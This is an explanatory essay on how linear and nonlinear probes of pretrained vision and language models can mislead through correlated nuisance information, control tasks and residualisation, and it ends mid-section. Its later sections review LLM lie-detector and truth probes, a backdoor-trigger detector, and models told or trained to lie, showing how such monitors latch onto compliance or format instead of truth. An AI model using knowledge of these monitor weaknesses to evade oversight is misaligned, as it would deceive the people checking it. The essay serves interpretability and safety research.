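# Why probes on pretrained models can mislead about how concepts are represented

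## What a probe measures and how extra information gets in

A probe is a small model that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger neural network to test whether that activity predicts some property of the input. The larger network is already trained, and the probe doesn't change it. If a probe on a language model's activity can tell nouns from verbs in sentences it wasn't trained on, then information about part of speech is present at that point in the network. Researchers disagree about what else this shows, and much of the difficulty comes from the other information in the activity.

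The encoder is the network under study, either a whole pretrained network or the part of one up to a chosen layer. It turns an input $x$, such as an image or a sentence, into a vector of numbers $h = f(x)$, called its features. The features are frozen when the researcher uses them without training the encoder any further. The target concept is the property the researcher wants to detect, and every input in the probing data has a label for it, such as noun or verb, square or heart, true or false.

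Most probes are linear. For a concept with a fixed set of values the usual choice is logistic regression:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + \beta)$$

Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one value of the concept and turns the features into a score, $\beta$ adds a constant, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $\beta$ until the correct labels get as much probability as possible. For a concept that is itself a number, such as the position of an object, researchers use ridge regression, which picks the weights $w$ that minimise

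$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top h_i - \beta)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher then scores the probe on inputs that were not used to train it, using accuracy in the first case and $R^2$ in the second. $R^2$ is the share of the label's variance that the predictions account for.

Researchers used classifiers of this sort before they were called probes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces them to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear classifier probes for image networks and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without changing it. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their probes'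 error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

That pattern can occur even though no layer can add information about the input, since each one computes only from the layer before. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, rather than how much information is there. In the same paper, passing images of handwritten digits through the random, untrained layers of a small network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so features can become easier to decode without the encoder having learned anything.

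Researchers use probes mainly because features are otherwise opaque. A mid-sized vision encoder outputs 768 numbers for an image, and nothing about them indicates what any of them stands for. A probe quickly answers a specific question, and it needs only labelled inputs and one pass through the encoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes proper uses of probes, including comparing layers, auditing for sensitive information and finding hypotheses that other methods can then test.

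### Why the features hold more than the concept

Nuisance information is everything the features encode besides the target concepts. What counts as nuisance therefore depends on what is being probed. Background, for example, is nuisance information when the target is shape. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) likewise models a chosen set of concepts and treats all remaining variation as nuisance. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) uses the term "distractor" for any information unrelated to the concept label.

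Pretrained features can contain a great deal of information beyond the concept being probed. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) froze DINOv2-B, a vision encoder trained on unlabelled images. A linear probe on its features classified the objects in ImageNet photographs with 84.5% accuracy. They then trained a decoder to reconstruct the photographs from the features. The decoder scored 0.49 on rFID, a measure of the distance between the reconstructed images and the originals, where lower is better. SD-VAE, a network built for reconstruction, scored 0.62, and a probe on its features was only about 8% accurate. A third encoder, MAE-B, allowed the best reconstruction (0.16), but its probe accuracy was only 68.0%.

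The result has two caveats. First, the decoder worked from 256 vectors of 768 numbers each, as many numbers as a 256-by-256 colour image has pixel values, whereas many probes see a single summary vector. Second, rFID compares sets of images statistically, so a decoder can also score well by filling in plausible texture. Still, the decoder could not have redrawn the images as it did from features that held only the object's class. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found low-level detail in frozen vision encoders, and got its best results by combining their last several layers.

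The case is stronger for text because there is a proof. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) covers decoder-only language models, the common kind that computes each position from the words before it. It proves that, for all parameter settings except a set of probability zero, two different prompts never produce the same feature vector at the last position, and that ordinary training preserves this property. Billions of comparisons on six models found no collisions. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the features. At each position in order, it tries vocabulary items until one reproduces the observed vector. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position, although the proof concerns only the last one.

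The proof implies that any property the prompt determines is "in" a language model's features, including properties nobody would want to credit the model with. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already observed that if features lose no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Saying that information is present therefore means almost nothing unless the researcher also says what kind of probe found it.

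*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) attributes the amount of information an encoder keeps to its training. Learning from unlabelled data does not push the encoder to favour factors that someone lists afterwards, and a network meant for many tasks benefits from representing more than any one of them requires.

### Three claims that rest on the same number

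Researchers use a high probe score to support claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe of a stated kind predicts it on a stated distribution of inputs. Both qualifications are necessary because, as Belinkov sets out formally, a probe's score depends on the probe, the encoder and the data used for each. Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring, where a probe has to work but doesn't have to explain anything. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector that recognised when a language model's hidden backdoor had been triggered, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%.

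A stronger claim is that the concept organises the features. This claim is about the whole feature vector, and researchers use it in at least two senses. Uselis and colleagues require linear factorization, meaning that each feature vector is a sum of one vector per concept value. Kutluozen and colleagues ask whether the concepts account for most of the variation in the features. An encoder can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

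The further claim that the model uses the concept links the features to the model's behaviour, and a probing experiment provides no evidence about that link. Belinkov attributes this to the procedure, in which the probe is trained after the encoder's training has ended and the original model's task plays no part in training the probe. The features may contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

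Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined one probe result against all of these claims. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (the last is inference to the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out problems, and the features formed three clearly separated clusters. The type of reasoning was clearly decodable on these data, but each type came from a single benchmark, and a probe trained to identify the benchmark also scored 100%. The researchers then used a regression to predict the features from the benchmark, number of answer options and response length. When they subtracted these predictions from the features, accuracy at identifying the type of reasoning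 dropped to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because benchmark and reasoning type coincided perfectly. The subtraction would have removed any real trace of reasoning type along with the format. These data cannot separate the two, so they don't support the claim about organisation. To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers pushed them from one cluster towards another while the model was generating its answers. The effect was not reliably larger than that of random pushes of the same size (p = 0.286).

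### The routes by which extra information misleads

Nuisance information can distort a probing result in four ways.

1. A correlate, that is, nuisance information that goes with the concept in the data used, can stand in for the concept, as benchmark format could in the study by Sahoo and colleagues and as background can for the object in a photograph, a substitution that ordinary probe accuracy does not expose, as *LeVLJEPA* (2026) points out.
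2. A flexible probe can build the answer itself out of other information, a risk that Hewitt and Liang gauge with control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary.
3. Nuisance information with no correlation to the concept can bend the probe's weights away from the direction along which the concept changes the features, because good weights must also cancel interference, and *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) argues that this interference largely determines where the weights point.
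4. Nuisance variance can raise or lower geometric scores, such as the share of the features' variance that the concepts explain, while the accuracy of the probe stays where it was.

Features that correlate with the concept and flexible probes both affect a probe's accuracy. Distorted probe weights and geometric scores are easier to miss because the accuracy can still be correct, and the error arises only when someone uses the probe to infer how the model represents features.

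### A small encoder with one nuisance

An encoder with three outputs is enough to see most of this. Let it produce

$$h = (a,\; b,\; 3n)$$

where $a$, $b$ and $n$ are independent and each equals $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One can think of $a$ as shape (square or heart), $b$ as colour (red or blue) and $n$ as background (light or dark). Shape and colour are the target concepts and background is the nuisance.

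A probe with weights $(1, 0, 0)$ recovers $a$ without error, and one with weights $(0, 1, 0)$ does the same for $b$. The three outputs have variances 1, 1 and 9, so the concepts account for 2/11 of the total variance, about 18%, and background accounts for the other 82%. (The share of feature variance explained by a linear map from the concepts to the features is called reverse predictivity.) Changing the factor 3 to 30 lowers the concepts' share to 2/902, about 0.2%, and removing the third output raises it to 100%, but both probes remain perfect in either case.

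The perfect probe for shape in this example doesn't establish how the features are organised. They are an exact sum of a shape vector, a colour vector and a background vector, so they factorize completely. Yet a plot of the data along the direction of greatest variance shows two clusters, light and dark, and no trace of shape. The probe also doesn't establish whether the model uses shape, because that depends on layers that the example leaves out. If the next layer takes in only the third output, shape has no effect on what the model does, even though the probe for it is still perfect.

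Now suppose the researcher collects data in which squares always have a light background and hearts a dark one, so that $n = a$ throughout. Any weights with $w_1 + 3w_3 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ then predict shape perfectly. A ridge probe with a very small penalty settles close to the shortest such vector, $(0.1,\, 0,\, 0.3)$. Its prediction is $0.1a + 0.9n$, so nine tenths of the weighting is on background. The probe is right half the time on data where shape and background vary independently, and wrong every time where their pairing is reversed, even though the first output contains a clean copy of shape. It relies mostly on background because the background signal is larger, so a smaller weight produces the same prediction.

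Flexible probes have a different problem, which is that they can compute the target themselves. Suppose the target is the product $ab$, which indicates whether shape and colour match in sign. It has zero correlation with each of the three outputs, so ridge or logistic regression on ample data learns weights of essentially zero. A probe with one hidden layer can learn the target perfectly by computing the product from $a$ and $b$, even though the encoder never computed it.

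In this example, the probes give the third output zero weight only because the nuisance $n$ appears in no other output. If the encoder also added some of $n$ to the first output, the shape probe would need a negative weight on the third output to cancel it.

Real encoders can show similar proportions. Kutluozen and colleagues ran ridge probes on the frozen features of DINOv3-B/16, a newer vision encoder, for drawn scenes of people and animals. The probes recovered the twelve position coordinates with an average $R^2$ of 0.88. A linear map from the positions explained only 0.18 of the variance in the features, compared with 0.02 for the same network with untrained weights. The match with 2/11 is a coincidence, and the remaining 0.82 is not all nuisance in the toy encoder's sense. Some of it may depend on position nonlinearly, which a linear map cannot capture.

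## Choosing data that separate the concept from what goes with it

Suppose that in a probing dataset, 90% of squares have light backgrounds and 90% of hearts have dark ones. A probe that uses only the background labels 90% of the shapes correctly. It also scores 90% on new images collected in the same way, so a held-out test set doesn't reveal the problem. The same probe scores 50% on images where shape and background vary independently, and 10% on images where the pairing is reversed, with 90% of squares on dark backgrounds and 90% of hearts on light ones.

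A probe that reads the shape itself but makes a mistake on one image in ten also scores about 90%, and it would do so on all three datasets. The background probe gets every agreeing image right and every conflicting image wrong, while the shape probe is about 90% accurate on both. A researcher who has labels for the background can therefore tell the two probes apart by scoring the conflicting images separately, without collecting new data. A test set of 200 images contains only about 20 conflicting images, but that is enough to distinguish 0% from 90%.

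Scores far below 50% are informative for the same reason. A probe that has learned nothing useful scores about 50% on a balanced two-way task, so a score of 10% means it has learned a feature whose correlation with the label is reversed in the new data.

### Which property the probe follows

If the concept and a correlate agree in every training example, the labels cannot decide between them. The outcome then depends on how far each one moves the features. Let $u$ be the change in the feature vector when the concept switches from $-1$ to $+1$, let $v$ be the change when the correlate does, and assume that the two changes add up. The average features of the two classes then differ by $u + v$, and a strongly penalised linear probe has weights that point roughly in that direction. Now take an example in which the concept is $+1$ and the correlate is $-1$. Its features lie at $(u - v)/2$ from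 the midpoint between the classes, so its score is proportional to

$$(u+v)^\top (u-v) = \lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2$$

The probe follows the concept if $u$ is longer than $v$, and the correlate if $v$ is longer. In the three-output encoder $(a, b, 3n)$, a change of shape moves the features by 2 and a change of background moves them by 6. The squares of these distances are 4 and 36, and the ridge probe weighted shape and background in the same one-to-nine ratio when the two always agreed.

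Researchers have tested this prediction on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using 37 properties of text that included language, capital letters, hedging and lying. They took the properties two at a time and trained a probe on passages in which the two always coincided, for example to tell Spanish computer code from English prose. They then tested the probe on Spanish prose and English code to find out which property it had learned. They could predict the result from one number per property, called its feature strength, much as ratings predict the results of chess games. On pairs not used to fit the strengths, the probe learned the stronger property 96.5% of the time. A property's strength closely tracked how far it moved the features, averaged over the words of the passage.

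Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest properties. Making the losing property more blatant, for example by making every sentence in a passage false, changed the winner in only one of 663 contests. Many accidental correlates are therefore likely to win over lying when someone trains a probe for it. The exact ranking is less reliable than the general rule, because language models wrote the passages and a person only spot-checked them, while the algebra supports the rule independently.

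Overlap in real data is usually imperfect, and the conflicting examples can then affect what the probe learns. With 90% agreement in the three-output encoder, a least-squares probe without a penalty puts all its weight on the first output, since nothing else fits every example. A ridge penalty can change this. Solving the ridge equations in this case shows that the probe follows the background on conflicting images once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.52 times the number of training examples. When conflicting images are rare, the probe follows shape as long as there are more than about $2\lambda/9$ of them, however many agreeing images there are. The experiments on Qwen3 also showed that the number of counterexamples mattered rather than the fraction.

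### When the label and its source coincide

In the reasoning study by Sahoo and colleagues, benchmark and reasoning type matched in every example. After the researchers subtracted what format predicted, probe accuracy fell to chance, and they concluded that the separation between reasoning types was due entirely to format.

This method is called residualisation. The new probe learns from what a regression on the nuisance variables $z$ leaves unexplained in the features:

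$$r = h - \hat{B}z - \hat{\beta}$$

Brain researchers use the same procedure. For instance, *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* describes regressing eight stimulus properties, such as brightness and contrast, out of magnetic recordings of the brain before decoding.

In the reasoning study, $z$ contained an indicator for each benchmark. A regression on these indicators predicts the average feature vector of each example's benchmark, so subtracting the prediction leaves all three benchmarks with practically the same average. Each benchmark was also a reasoning type, so almost no linear signal remains for a probe to use in distinguishing the types. This would happen with any encoder, even one with an output devoted to reasoning type. In the three-output encoder with $n = a$ throughout, regressing out the background reduces the first output to zero, although that output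 is a clean copy of shape.

The drop was therefore almost certain before anyone ran the model. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the regression may have removed real signal. They suggest subtracting only option count and response length, but leave that analysis to future work.

Their other checks also don't settle whether the probe relied on format or on reasoning. The probe was still nearly perfect when they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, so option count alone does not explain the separation. They also report that a classifier given only the option count scored 33.3%, which they take as a sign that option count is an exploitable cue, but that score means the classifier had learned nothing. All the two-option problems were abductive, so a classifier that used this fact and guessed between the other two types would score 66.7%.

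The researchers then compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types, assigning each text to the description whose features were most similar. This matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the model reasons similarly on all three benchmarks. Over 750 texts, however, a gap of nine points is about five standard errors, which suggests a weak difference between the types. The descriptions may be too crude to capture a larger one.

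The steering experiment covered at most 15 problems that the model had got wrong. Steering towards another reasoning type corrected 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for steering in random directions, and five of the 20 random directions did at least as well. A test this small would probably have missed a moderate effect.

Residualisation is also hard to interpret when the overlap is only partial. If two evenly split $\pm 1$ variables agree in 90% of examples, their correlation is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. A regression of the concept $c$ on the correlate $k$ then predicts $0.8k$, and the remainder $c - 0.8k$ has a variance of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Residualisation thus removes 64% of the concept's variance, even if the encoder has an output that depends only on the concept.

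The effect on accuracy can be large. Suppose the shape output is $a$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe on this output alone is right 97.7% of the time. After residualisation, the signal is only $\pm 0.2$ in the agreeing 90% of images and $\pm 1.8$ in the rest, and accuracy falls to 69%. This drop could easily be mistaken for evidence that much of the original accuracy came from the background, although the output contains only shape and noise.

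Residualisation can also remove too little. A linear regression removes only what depends linearly on the nuisance variables, so if the features also encode, say, the square of the response length, a probe can still use that. Whether accuracy drops or holds up after residualisation, the result doesn't prove which of the two, the concept or the correlate, the probe relied on. *Hierarchical modelling of functional brain networks in population and individuals* reports no consensus among brain researchers on whether to regress out such variables before making predictions. It suggests that someone who wants only the most accurate prediction may leave them in, though this makes the result harder to interpret.

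### Object probes trained without the object

Objects in photographs often have correlates that nobody planned, such as pastures for horses and roads for cars. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can perform by relying on such correlates, using the image classifier ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object. For each object, they trained a linear probe on 50 photographs that contained it and 50 that did not. They then collected 50 new photographs that the probe wrongly flagged as containing the object, and trained a second probe to distinguish these false alarms from ordinary photographs without the object.

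The second probe was trained only on photographs that did not contain the object, yet it detected the object in test photographs with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the standard probe. The weight vectors of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, the probes for sink and toilet, which tend to appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

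The 74% result is good evidence that a probe can score well from things that merely resemble or accompany the object. The cosine similarity between the two probes is weaker evidence that the standard probe relied on such things, because the researchers used that probe to select the false alarms, which bound the second probe to resemble it to some degree. Some false alarms may also share real parts with the object, as a cow does with a horse, and a probe that responds to legs and hide has learned more about horses than one that responds to grass.

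Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures to report alongside accuracy. For one of these, hard accuracy, they replace the background of each test photograph with a random image that does not contain the object. This lowered the standard probe's accuracy from 82.9% to 55.1%. They also trained a probe to place its evidence within the object's outline. Its accuracy fell less, from 63.3% to 59.0%, but was much lower than the standard probe's on ordinary photographs. No method scored above 61% on the altered images, so part of the drop may come from the encoder, which learned from natural photographs and may represent objects on mismatched backgrounds poorly.

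The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. It was 0.161 for the standard probe and 0.231 for the outline-trained one. A probe that spread its evidence evenly over the picture would score the share of the picture that the object covers, so the scores are hard to interpret without that baseline.

Augmentation robustness measures how little a change that leaves the concept alone moves the features along the probe's direction. If $\Delta h$ is the change in the features and $w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, the score is

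$$1 - \frac{|w^\top \Delta h|}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert}$$

averaged over images. The standard probe scored 0.989 for mirror images and 0.938 for new backgrounds, and the outline-trained probe scored 0.990 for new backgrounds. Such numbers look better than they are, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given change and would score close to 1. The shortfall from 1 is more useful, and for new backgrounds it was about six times as large for the standard probe.

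More training photographs improved the standard probe's accuracy, but they did not help a probe whose weights were the difference between the two classes' average features. As the algebra above shows, that difference is $u + 0.8v$ with 90% agreement, and collecting more photographs in the same proportions does not change it. In the three-output encoder, such a probe gets every conflicting image wrong no matter how many images it is trained on.

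### Tests of truth probes

Several research groups have trained probes to predict whether a statement is true, hoping to find out what a language model believes or when it is lying. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt one such probe, a small neural network, for LLaMA 30b. They trained it on simple statements about topics such as cities, animals and companies, then tested it on scientific facts, which were not in the training data. It was 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. They then negated the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Even when they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts was only 53% to 60%.

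Accuracy below 50% suggests that the probe relies on a property whose correlation with truth has reversed. The original statements contained few negations, and in data like these a statement is usually true when the things it mentions belong together, as Paris and France do. Adding "not" reverses the statement's truth but leaves that association unchanged. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have coincided with truth in their data, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. They argue that researchers cannot eliminate all of these, because a training set needs statements whose truth is known and undisputed, and such statements have much else in common.

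*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) addresses the negation problem with a classifier that was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies. The paper identifies two directions in the features. True statements lie on the same side along the first direction whether or not they are negated, while negation swaps the sides of true and false statements along the second.

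Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the original failure had more to do with the language model than with the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 0 if the ranking is completely reversed. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with the most capable model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success here meant only an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar for claiming that a model represents truth consistently.

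The results also depend on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds well. At layer 7, the direction that negation reverses explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%.

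A researcher who tested only affirmative statements would have found layers 4 and 15 equally good. But the choice of layer does not explain the 2023 failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their result fits better with the view that older models represented truth less consistently, although their nonlinear probe may also have contributed. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes on newer models worked less well on statements that take several steps to check, such as arithmetic with more than one operation.

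A truth probe can also fail when the format changes. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended in a lie, but very poorly on longer conversations where the lie came earlier.

The most direct test is to reverse the suspected correlates. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had language models answer factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the resulting data, the role instruction perfectly predicts whether the answer is true. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both the true and the false answer follow the role instruction, so the instruction no longer predicts which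 answer is true.

They also built a dataset to test whether probes detect compliance instead of truth. The model gets a question such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and an incorrect one in square brackets, so only the incorrect answers follow the instruction. The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Role instruction differs | Same role instruction | Truth breaks the instruction |
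|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Stated facts, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes have similar scores in the first column, even though two of them do worse than guessing when the role instruction is the same for both answers. All four rank compliant falsehoods above non-compliant truths. The researchers trained their own probe, in the last row, on data that include questions with an order to give the wrong answer, which breaks the link between truth and compliance. They designed the data for that purpose, so the probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising.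 Its score of 0.976 is better evidence, because the role-play data differ more from its training data.

These results depend on how von Klinski and colleagues define a lie, which is an answer that contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role as an assistant. If the goal were instead to learn what the model treats as true while it plays a flat-earther, a probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs would be correct, and the assistant's beliefs would be the nuisance information.

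Other correlates probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests with reversed correlates, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role instruction. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) developed that probe and found a similar gap in *Did You Lie* when they changed where the lies came from. Detectors based on internal activity or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on truths) of 0.81 to 0.85 for models told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 for 13 models trained to lie.

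### Designs and what they cost

A crossed design includes every combination of concept and correlate in equal numbers, so that the correlate alone predicts the label no better than guessing. Separating reasoning type from benchmark format would require deductive, inductive and abductive problems in each of the three formats. That makes nine combinations, six of which someone would have to write. The number of combinations grows quickly with more correlates. A two-valued concept with ten two-valued correlates has 2,048, and some may almost never occur naturally. The design also protects only against correlates the researcher has thought of.

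In the experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled according to the weaker property, let the probe classify the other correctly for 69% of the pairs of properties. Most failures occurred when the weaker property was a behaviour such as lying, which is where a researcher would need the method most.

If the data already exist, a researcher can balance them by leaving examples out. With 1,000 examples and 90% agreement, the researcher would keep the 100 conflicting examples and only 100 of the agreeing ones, losing 80% of the data. Giving the conflicting examples extra weight keeps all 1,000, but the estimates are only about as precise as those from 360 equally weighted examples. Leaving examples out can also narrow the range of the data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of predicting physical strength from brain scans. Matching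 men and women on strength removes sex as a cue but also discards much of the data from the strongest and weakest people.

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Italy". This keeps topic, length and style almost the same without anyone having to list them. The method requires changing the concept by itself, which is easy for a city's country and hard for the type of reasoning a problem requires. Changing the concept can also change something correlated with it. The probe in the fourth row of the table was trained on almost 130,000 replies, paired as true and false replies to the same prompt. It performed well when the role instruction was the same for both answers, but it had the lowest score of all when truth and compliance conflicted. Using the same prompt for both replies removes the prompt as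 a cue, but the probe can still use any other difference between true and false replies.

Researchers can also hold out whole groups, training the probe on some topics, sources or kinds of lie and testing it on others. Later work on image encoders does the same with visual styles. This can expose correlates that nobody suspected, provided that they differ between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes reached more than 80% accuracy on a held-out topic but failed on negation, because the topics differed in subject matter and hardly at all in grammar. The method also requires several groups that each contain every value of the concept. The reasoning study could not have used it, since each of its benchmarks had only one reasoning type. Even when a probe fails on the held-out group, the failure does not identify the correlate responsible.

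A check that takes less work is to train a classifier on surface features alone and compare its accuracy with the probe's. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) developed this check for a related problem, determining from a language model's features whether a benchmark's questions were in its training data. The surface features include the average of the word vectors before the model processes them, short character sequences, measures of length and punctuation, and how predictable the text is to a different model that was not trained on it. Excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the same kind of classifier on these surface features. If the surface classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model computed anything. This check would not have exposed the role of compliance in the truth probes, because compliance depends on what the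 instruction means.

The size of the difference is also hard to interpret. In simulations without any true effect, Braun enlarged the set of surface features from 96 to 1,200 numbers per item. The surface classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, because a larger set of features is harder to fit with the same number of examples, and the rate of false detections rose from 3% to 99%. A researcher could therefore produce a positive result by choosing a large and thorough set of surface features.

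Braun tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, which cancels out any surface score that is the same for all layers. Surface differences can also become easier or harder to decode with depth, so Braun estimates a correction for this by splitting the clean reference texts into two groups with different surface features. On real models, this estimate varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the test statistic did under random relabelling. Allowing for that variation raised the p-value of the one apparent detection from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

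## Choosing the probe and the baselines

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its accuracy may come from those examples instead of the encoder. In English, for instance, "the" is always a determiner and "house" is nearly always a noun. If the features reveal which word is present, a probe can memorise each word's usual part of speech and score well, even if the encoder represents nothing about grammar.

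Numbers cause the same problem. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on untrained language models scored 0.86 to 0.89 on tasks that compare numbers. The probes probably learned a value for each number, which was possible because the training and test data shared individual numbers, though not pairs.

Testing a probe only on words or numbers absent from its training data would keep memorisation from raising its score. In running text, though, this would exclude all the common words, so researchers have looked for ways to measure how much a probe could gain by memorising. They developed the main methods between 2018 and 2022, mostly while probing language models for grammar.

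### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed keeping the features and the probe but replacing the real labels with arbitrary ones. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018 that gives each word a vector and then adds information about the rest of the sentence in two further layers. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, their control task works as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the text.
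2. Draw a tag at random for each word, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and score it on held-out sentences.

A probe can do well on this task only by working out which word is present and looking up the tag it memorised. Some test words never occur in the training sentences, which keeps the best possible accuracy a little below 100%. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

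$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

The table gives the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

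The large hidden layer gains 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so most of its extra capacity is used only when there is something to memorise. Shrinking it to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not help consistently. It lowered the selectivity of a probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

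Even the linear probe tagged 71.2% of the words with their random tags. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study on counting characters, argues that control tasks do not suit its setting, partly because its probe is a single linear layer, which has little capacity to memorise. That is a weak reason on its own, given how much Hewitt and Liang's linear probe memorised.

Low selectivity doesn't show where a probe's accuracy comes from, because a probe that could have memorised the tags may still have read them from the features. High selectivity doesn't show that the probe read the concept rather than something correlated with it, because randomising the labels removes their link to both. It is therefore weaker evidence than Barez and colleagues suggest when they write that it indicates the features genuinely encode the property. In the reasoning study by Sahoo and colleagues,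 for example, a probe that read only the format of each benchmark could still have had high selectivity.

A control task also has to match the shortcut the researcher suspects. Belinkov notes that the original control task suits properties of single words, and that how to extend it to whole sentences is less clear. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control task to position. Its probes predict whether patching in a feature vector from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer. Patching in vectors from early in the reasoning works more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a vector's position.

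One control therefore gives all vectors at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recover position. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, so position predicts the labels as well as before but nothing else does. The real probes beat this control by 0.284 AUROC on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good evidence that they used something besides position.

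### The dispute over probe size

Hewitt and Liang's results favour small probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, whatever its size. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the label $T$ and the features $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

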